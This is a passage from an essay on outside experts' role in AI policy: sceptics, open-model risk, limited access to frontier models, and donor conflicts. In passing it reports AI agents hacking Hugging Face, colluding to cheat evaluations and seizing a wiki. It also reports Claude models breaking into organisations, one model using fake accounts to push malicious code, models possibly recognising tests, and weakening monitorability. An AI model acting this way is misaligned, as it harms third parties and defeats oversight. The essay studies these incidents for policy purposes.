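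It is harder to find a decision that the essay changed. The Senate held a hearing on AI in May 2025, about three weeks after the essay came out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that neither the senators nor Altman and his fellow executives had treated AI as more than a "Normal Technology and Mere Tool". Legislators usually assume that a new technology will resemble earlier ones, so the essay probably gave many of them a better argument for what they already believed.

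*ai is not normal technology*, a rebuttal on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will diffuse slowly. Some critics of the industry also reject the label. Watters (2026) argued against it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a published talk from a university series on AI in education. Calling a technology normal can imply that schools have to accept it, a conclusion Gebru and Bender would also dispute.

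### Openly released models

When a company releases a model openly, it publishes the weights so that anyone can download, study and modify the model. Researchers without a company's budget depend on such models. But the company can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

In early 2024 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and more than twenty colleagues argued that officials should judge open models by their "marginal risk", the additional harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or an internet search. For example, an open model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk, because many other tools can do the same and email filters already exist. They found that most studies of the dangers of open models had not made this comparison.

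The US government was then deciding whether to restrict open models. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to study the question, and in July 2024 one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised against restrictions for the time being. The agency adopted the idea of marginal risk, cited the researchers' paper and recommended that the government keep monitoring the evidence. It clearly drew on the researchers' work, and this is probably the best evidence that any of the sceptics influenced a federal decision. It is less certain that they changed the outcome, because Meta and many start-ups and investors also opposed restrictions.

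Li's campaign against SB 1047 is the other obvious candidate, but Newsom's reasons for the veto didn't include her concern for open research.

By 2026 some of the restrictions researchers objected to came from companies. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* describes critics of Anthropic's limits on Mythos, who wanted defenders everywhere to have the model and feared a growing gap between those who can find software flaws and those who have to fix them. In June, Anthropic announced that it would silently limit the help its models gave with some AI research, which it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and then reported that Anthropic had dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers, a much faster change than scientists usually achieve in law.

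Mythos also makes the 2024 advice less reassuring. If an open model could find flaws as well as Mythos does, far more people would have an ability that only a few have now. The researchers' method could then support a restriction that it did not support in 2024.

### Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus

Yann LeCun, the most famous defender of open models, was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. When he defended open release to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023, Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models and hoped to benefit from their popularity, so his statement counts as company testimony. He has since left to found a start-up that pursues a different approach to AI. Because the start-up does not train the most capable general-purpose models, he now fits the definition of an outside expert, though he has a commercial interest that he should disclose.

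LeCun has kept his views since leaving Meta, which suggests that they are his own. Meta's position was less stable, and in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly as it approached superintelligence. Academics who rely on a company to argue for open research can lose its support when its plans change.

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them larger won't fix this. He also supports strict rules for AI. In May 2023 he testified alongside Altman before Blumenthal's subcommittee and called for safety reviews before companies deploy AI widely, similar to those for new drugs, and for a new agency to oversee them. He had also signed the pause letter. He thinks companies are selling systems that nobody can rely on, and that this is a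 reason to regulate them however far away superintelligence is.

### Other people's uses of the arguments

Politicians and lobbyists can adopt a sceptic's doubts about catastrophic risk without accepting the sceptic's policy conclusions. In September 2026, Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax", which somewhat resembles Gebru and Bender's response to the pause letter. Gebru and Bender concluded that governments should regulate what companies are doing now, whereas Trump preferred a voluntary accord.

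The day before West testified, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which lobbies for lower taxes and lighter regulation, wrote to the same committee. Its *TPA Urges Senate Banking Committee to Embrace Pro-Innovation AI Policies* (2026) asked senators to address "real-world harms through existing legal frameworks", reject burdensome rules and replace the states' AI laws with a single federal framework. The alliance could easily have reached this position independently, though its emphasis on real-world harms resembles AI Now's and its trust in existing law resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's. Unlike the alliance, West wanted more supervision of the industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules that several states have passed.

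The argument about diffusion is useful to people who want faster adoption. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby suggested that the contest with China may depend less on which country builds the smartest model than on which one uses AI throughout its economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also think adoption matters more than invention, but they regard slow adoption in risky settings as a safeguard.

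### Replies to the events of 2026

AI systems improved quickly in 2026 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave sceptics more evidence to account for, but some barely changed their views. In *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026), a podcast by Dreaming Against The Machine, the computer scientist Cal Newport disputed what he saw as revived claims of doom. It was released the day after 20 governments called for stronger controls. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. He based this partly on a book review he had written in 2005.

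Narayanan gave the most detailed response, telling a machine learning conference in July that his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he added, "We're not AI skeptics."

In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work AI had automated, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan replied that several steps lie between handing tasks to AI and an explosion, and that none follows automatically from the one before. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expected AI research to go the same way, with people doing the hard-to-specify work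 between tasks.

He also wanted those people to stay involved so that humans could keep control. He argued that regulators should concentrate on fully closed-loop self-improvement, with no people involved, which he thought was a better target than the computing thresholds in current laws. His position is similar to that of the AI company employees who had asked in July for ways to pace automated AI development. In taking it, he also concedes that competition might remove the human bottleneck that he expects to slow AI development.

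Evidence against one step in Narayanan's argument appeared two months later. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cited an assessment by METR that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Narayanan could answer that benchmarks measure invention and are weak evidence about diffusion. That answer would defend his view of the economy better than his view of catastrophic risk, because a model can attack computers before most businesses have learned to use it.

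Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, thought their best arguments showed only that change might be slower and less extreme than others expect. Williams also thought that people who predict superintelligence had the better record of forecasting AI's abilities. In a 2022 tournament, expert forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Those forecasters weren't the academics discussed here, so their mistake is weak evidence about Narayanan. But the claim that language models only repeat their training data is hard to defend after November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude.

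Samrat X and Sharma (2026) responded to sceptics of the companies' motives in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They accepted that Amodei, Altman and Musk might have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, but thought dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

The remaining disagreement about timing can be fairly small. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50. Both thought either figure was high enough that governments needed a plan.

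## What outside scientists can know without access to frontier models

AI companies hold much of the evidence on how quickly they are automating their own research and on whether the newest models are safe, and Narayanan and other academics can't examine it. An academic who advises a government can work from what the companies publish and sell, or ask a company for more and accept its conditions.

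### What the companies keep private

Developers use new models internally before selling them, and never sell some of them. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An academic who had tested every model on the market would have learned nothing directly about this prototype.

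Outsiders also rarely know what data a model learned from or what behaviour its developer rewarded. They may see a model cheat on a test without being able to tell whether its training encouraged cheating. METR wants investigators to be able to answer such questions by searching the training data and retraining models with parts of it removed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

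Companies' records of their own failures are private too, and they can be enormous. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, which staff found in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. They came across those transcripts while assembling records requested by METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, which no outsider could have done, and found nothing else as serious.

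Academics also lack the computing power to repeat many experiments. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Few university groups could afford that much for a single short study, and retraining a frontier model would cost far more.

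### What anyone can study

Outside scientists can still learn a lot by testing any model on sale and examining the inner workings of any that a developer has released openly. Their findings about how open models learn may well apply to closed ones. But studying open models won't reveal a dangerous ability that appears first in a closed one.

Developers release most major models with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. Some also publish longer risk reports. An academic can check whether the conclusions in these documents follow from the evidence, though the company has chosen which evidence to include.

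Outside scientists can do theoretical work without access to frontier models. For example, they can argue that a system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. That argument applies to whatever model a company is training and can justify looking for resistance to shutdown, but it can't establish whether a particular model would resist.

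Outsiders sometimes find things the companies have missed. According to Stan, two researchers searching the internet discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, an incident no monitoring system had caught. In September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten more sites that nobody had disclosed.

### Degrees of access

The public interface, meaning the website or paid service that any customer can use, is good for showing that a model can do something. If a professor gets a model to write a working cyberattack, that proves the model can do it, and other people can repeat the test. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the developer's safeguards may have blocked the request or the professor may have asked in the wrong way. Developers can also change a model without telling anyone. If Anthropic had kept its June policy of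 silently limiting help with some AI research, outsiders would have underestimated the model's ability to help with that research.

With fuller technical access, researchers can retrain a model, turn off its safeguards or read the private reasoning it writes before it answers. This lets them estimate what a determined misuser could do with the model, and sometimes explain why the model behaved as it did. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, but could not retrain them. According to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, the testers said they would need to retrain the model themselves and examine the final version before they could reliably judge its risky abilities.

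Outsiders who can test a model before its release can raise an alarm while the developer can still act on it. METR's list of published work includes such tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. These tests support claims about a particular version of a model on a particular date. But they often come late, because a company's staff may already have been using the model for months. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing was inadequate for this reason.

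With internal documents, outsiders can make claims about the company as well as its models. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received an internal review, answers to its questions, and passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report. Reviewers can use such material to judge whether a safety argument still holds given the information withheld from the public, but not to discover problems the company has failed to record. To address this limit, a METR employee spent three weeks that spring attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

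### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The report supports this with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm.

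*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic argued, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

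The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An academic with only the public version could have found flaws in the argument, but would probably have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but did not alter any conclusion.

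Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company could no longer veto the team's conclusions. It kept the power to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

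Three weeks later METR published two reports on automated research, drawing on extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

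METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. This helps readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In October the reviewers had seen relatively little and could publish their whole review. They had seen far more in November, but outsiders were less able to check their conclusions.

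### Ajeya Cotra and the Hugging Face investigation

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who briefed senators with Hinton in September 2026, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with her colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

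OpenAI gave the independent investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. This let them work out why agents had joined the attack, which nobody could have done from Hugging Face's evidence alone. The agreement limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what they did not examine: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. Nearly all their data came from one week in July, although OpenAI had traced related behaviour back to May.

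The investigators' only payment was the computing credits. They published 91 pages of their own the same day OpenAI published 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They had not seen OpenAI's document beforehand and did not vouch for it.

News reports of the Senate briefing called Cotra an independent researcher. OpenAI neither employed nor paid her, but she had seen the transcripts only because OpenAI let her. She could tell senators first-hand what the agents had done, which Hinton and Max Tegmark couldn't. But she couldn't tell them from the investigation whether OpenAI could now prevent another attack, which is presumably what a senator considering a new law would most have wanted to know.

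### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes occupy a middle position. They have public money, some have access to classified intelligence about weapons and hackers, and developers have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with them. But the British and American institutes test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. The EU's AI Office has a stronger position because it doesn't need the developer's consent.

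Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has regular early access to AI models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, draws on AISI's pre-release tests to show that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A professor who saw each model only after its release, without its private reasoning, would find this trend hard to detect.

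Testing can also go wrong. During a British test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, since those models may have been trained better or may only have been better at recognising a test. A minister who heard only from Anthropic might not have known that the question was open.

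### Access on a company's terms

Access lets outsiders learn more, but it gives the company some power over them. The company can end the arrangement, narrow the questions or insist on confidentiality. Evaluators who expect to need access again have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody threatens them.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors face much stricter rules about such ties.

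In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Its October and November findings were also unflattering. In each case, though, METR agreed that the current risk was low, so Anthropic could publish the criticism and carry on. Nobody yet knows what the company would do if evaluators concluded that it had to withdraw a profitable model.

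Some confidentiality is reasonable. Anthropic says it withholds certain details because they could help malicious users, and others, such as its training methods, because they are commercially sensitive. A government might accept the first reason and still want its own experts to see everything. The second reason is harder to accept when the evidence is being kept from officials, who can also keep trade secrets.

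METR found one workable compromise for its first industry-wide study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Having four participants also made METR less dependent on the goodwill of any one company.

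### Proposals for guaranteed access

Most proposals aim to give outsiders a right to something that they now get as a favour.

California's legislature ignored its experts' proposal of a safe harbour for researchers who probe companies' models. In October 2024, US copyright officials had already refused to exempt this kind of research, partly because the obstacle was the companies' control of user accounts, which copyright law doesn't govern. The European code of practice offers more protection. Developers that sign it promise to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings. The promise binds only the signatories and doesn't protect every researcher who tests a model.

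Illinois will require audits from 2028, but academics won't see all the evidence that the auditors do. Some people want compulsory investigations after serious incidents. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter thought legislators should consider forcing companies that wouldn't agree. METR itself proposed much of the same access in July, but would leave companies to decide whether to grant it.

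So far, AI companies have given outside scientists access to models voluntarily sooner than the law has required it. In a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio wished that the US government would require developers to let groups like SecureBio test models before release. The government has not done so, but by October 2026 SecureBio was evaluating models for Anthropic at the company's invitation.

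Public computing has attracted the least opposition. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers computing time, though a bill to make it permanent failed in the 2023–2024 Congress. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster, but the legislature still has to fund its construction. Britain opened a large research supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in 2025. Such machines let academics run bigger experiments on open models but don't give them access to closed ones.

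### When the lack of access mattered to officials

Outsiders have been at the greatest disadvantage when officials wanted facts about a particular company's models. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Bengio and Russell had nothing comparable to Amodei's study of biological weapons.

Lack of access matters more when a company's account is wrong. After Claude's break-ins came to light, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected its tests to the internet, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reported that Amodei accepted the letter could have been handled better. An academic could have objected that a faulty setup doesn't explain why a model would attack a stranger's system once it reached the internet, but the transcripts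 needed to test the explanation belonged to Anthropic.

Access mattered much less when officials were deciding what the law should be. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm discussed how existing law might hold developers responsible for damage, a question that doesn't require access to a model's weights. Sam Altman, the executive with the best access to the evidence, declined an invitation to the hearing, according to the subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

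Two other witnesses had partly solved the problem of access. Kokotajlo, who no longer had access at OpenAI, quoted a public statement by one of its current researchers about how much staff now depended on AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, could draw on his organisation's work inside several companies. He told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter's access weakens the claim that only people who build frontier models can give officials useful facts about them, but it also shows how much outsiders still depend on the builders' permission.

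Outside experts can make some arguments without access to frontier models, because the lack of knowledge about those models is part of the evidence. In July, Senator Maria Cantwell drew on Asad Ramzanali's testimony when she called for a strong federal testing system, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ramzanali could make that case without knowing what OpenAI's unreleased models could do, since the government didn't know either.

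## Funding and conflicts of interest

Outside experts are often paid by people who have strong views on AI or shares in the companies that build it. An adviser has a conflict of interest when the adviser, or whoever pays them, stands to gain from a particular answer. A conflict doesn't make the advice wrong, but officials should know about it, whether the adviser warns of an AI catastrophe, doubts that one will happen, or runs an AI company.

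### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

Most accusations against outside experts concern Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. It has given away $7 billion, much of it for global health, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

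In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who ran the closed AI forums with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

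The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known of these programmes, which trains people with technical expertise and helps them find government or think-tank posts for a year or two. Open Philanthropy was its first funder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $14 million came from two charities that manage giving for many donors, so the filings don't show who gave it.

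Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called Horizon's fellowships a conflict of interest because the AI industry's people could end up writing AI laws. Horizon replied that it doesn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views (Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

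The fellows had access, but it is hard to see a consistent effect on what their offices proposed. Blumenthal wanted a new regulator and licences for AI developers, but the other three senators proposed neither in their roadmap.

Open Philanthropy also gave $5.5 million in April 2023 to RAND, a research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he chose. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records another $10.5 million in October 2023 and lists three more gifts that total $13.5 million. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. The October gift probably came too late to pay for that work, though the April one may have helped. Matheny had worked in Biden's White House before he joined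 RAND, so officials there would probably have listened to him without a donor's support.

Matheny had also been the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown centre where Helen Toner worked when she testified to Congress. CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. An official who heard similar advice from RAND, CSET and a Horizon fellow might have thought that three independent sources agreed, without realising they shared a donor.

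The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, relied on other donors. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated digital coins that the institute valued at about $665 million. Musk's donation came eight years before the letter, but he signed the letter in the same month that he registered his own AI company, xAI. A six-month pause by the leading labs would have given xAI time to catch up.

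### David Sacks's version of the charge

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company or industry gets the government to write rules that serve its interests. Anthropic's Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

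A few weeks later Sacks extended the accusation to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development, and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Buterin, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

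Weiss-Blatt has fairly strong evidence that a few donors pay for much of this work, but the evidence for Sacks's claim that they manufactured public distrust of AI is much weaker. The $1 billion includes money for studying AI risk as well as campaigning about it, so not all of it was for publicity. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show that donors influenced opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If he is right, the public's fears are mostly different from those the donors paid to publicise.

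Sacks and Politico's sources also disagreed about who benefits from the money. In 2023, Politico's sources feared that talk of distant dangers would help technology companies by distracting Congress from regulating what they were already doing. Sacks thought the same network was producing too many rules and hurting start-ups. Both could be right if expensive rules protect large companies from new competitors. But Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with modest revenue.

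Sacks also has a conflict of interest. Gizmodo pointed out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and such investors tend to gain from light regulation.

### Anthropic's founders and their donations

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these ties and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors. However, Open Philanthropy also backed OpenAI early on, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

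These connections may soon involve far more money. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, Transformer put their pledges at $37.8 billion, more than five times what Coefficient has given away since it began. The company has also pledged 5 per cent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and its stock market listing in November makes it easier to turn shares into donations. But the founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

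Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. Her example was Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents and had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from a Facebook fortune, so her argument applies better to future grants than to that one. If Anthropic's staff become the main donors, an evaluator could depend on funding from people whose shares might lose value because of its findings.

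The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and told Transformer that it had also declined other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. When Transformer wrote about the subject in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees. Policies like METR's are harder to apply when employees donate through a fund that pools money from many people. Coefficient has been inviting outside donors into its funds, and Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that it directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025.

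### Company money in Congress and universities

Technology companies have paid for congressional staff in much the same way. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in government on temporary fellowships. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 per cent of the operating funds for a group of AI fellows in Congress, including money for their salaries (The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*). Most of the association's other technology programmes rely on the federal government or scientific foundations.

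Objections to Horizon's fellowships apply at least as strongly to the fellowships funded by the five companies. Open Philanthropy, which funded Horizon, had views on AI policy and ties to developers, but the companies were paying for staff who might work on laws that would apply to them directly.

Companies also pay for a large part of academic AI research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A computer vision grant may not affect what a professor thinks about licensing, but anyone who hopes for another grant has a reason not to antagonise the company.

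Experts who doubt catastrophic risk also have donors. Timnit Gebru's research institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and others. Those foundations already funded work on inequality and civil rights, so they could be accused of buying attention to discrimination as easily as Moskovitz can be accused of buying attention to extinction. In both cases, the researchers usually held their views before they received the money.

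### Shares, start-ups and LawZero

Personal shareholdings are a more direct financial interest than grants. Forbes estimated that each Anthropic founder owned about 1.8 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $6.8 billion at February's valuation. A founder who gave away 80 per cent of that stake would still hold shares worth more than $1 billion, and their value would depend partly on how governments regulate AI.

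Some outside experts have AI companies of their own, including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Li opposed SB 1047, as did one of her company's investors. The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety supported the bill, and Hendrycks was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. Critics pointed out that the bill's audits might bring Gray Swan customers, and in July 2024 Hendrycks gave up his shares in the company.

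Yoshua Bengio's main competing interest is LawZero, the non-profit AI safety laboratory he founded. Before Canada and Germany committed millions to it, LawZero had raised about $30 million from donors that included Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Bengio recommended non-profit safety laboratories to the US Senate two years before he founded LawZero, so he can't have made that recommendation to please its donors. But LawZero now benefits when governments follow such advice, and he should remind them of this when he gives it.

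### How money could bias advice

Donors can influence policy without changing anybody's mind, by paying people who already agree with them. Those people can then afford to work on policy full-time, and officials meet them more often. Of the ways funding can bias policy, this one has the best evidence. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of charitable funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests, though a funder could have other reasons to turn down a protest group.

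Funding also affects which questions people study. A researcher may report every result honestly and still spend years on a subject because somebody will pay for it. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and tests of models fit that description well. Research on how governments could enforce a halt is much less useful to a developer. The incentive clearly favors testing models, but its size is unclear because nobody can observe the research that scientists would have done with different funders.

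The most serious accusation is that money changes what experts say. Medicine has good evidence of this kind of problem. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that studies sponsored by drug and device manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. In AI, the clearest cases concern employees of the companies, such as Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such terms after the press reported them, and he kept the shares.

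Comparing what outside experts said before and after they had a financial interest can help show whether money changed their advice. Bengio called for licences both before and after he founded LawZero, and LeCun kept his views after leaving Meta, so neither seems to have changed his advice for money. This comparison can't detect what experts chose not to say, such as a harsh sentence that an evaluator decided not to publish.

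### Criticism of a funder's allies

Giving advice that could hurt one's funders is some evidence of independence. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre called the company's attempt to build self-improving AI reckless. It also objected that Anthropic had removed its promises to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the revision that Karnofsky led.

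Max Tegmark signed, although Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with him, had been an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. These scientists and campaigners are not just Anthropic's lobbyists. They shared part of David Sacks's complaint, saying that Anthropic had "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

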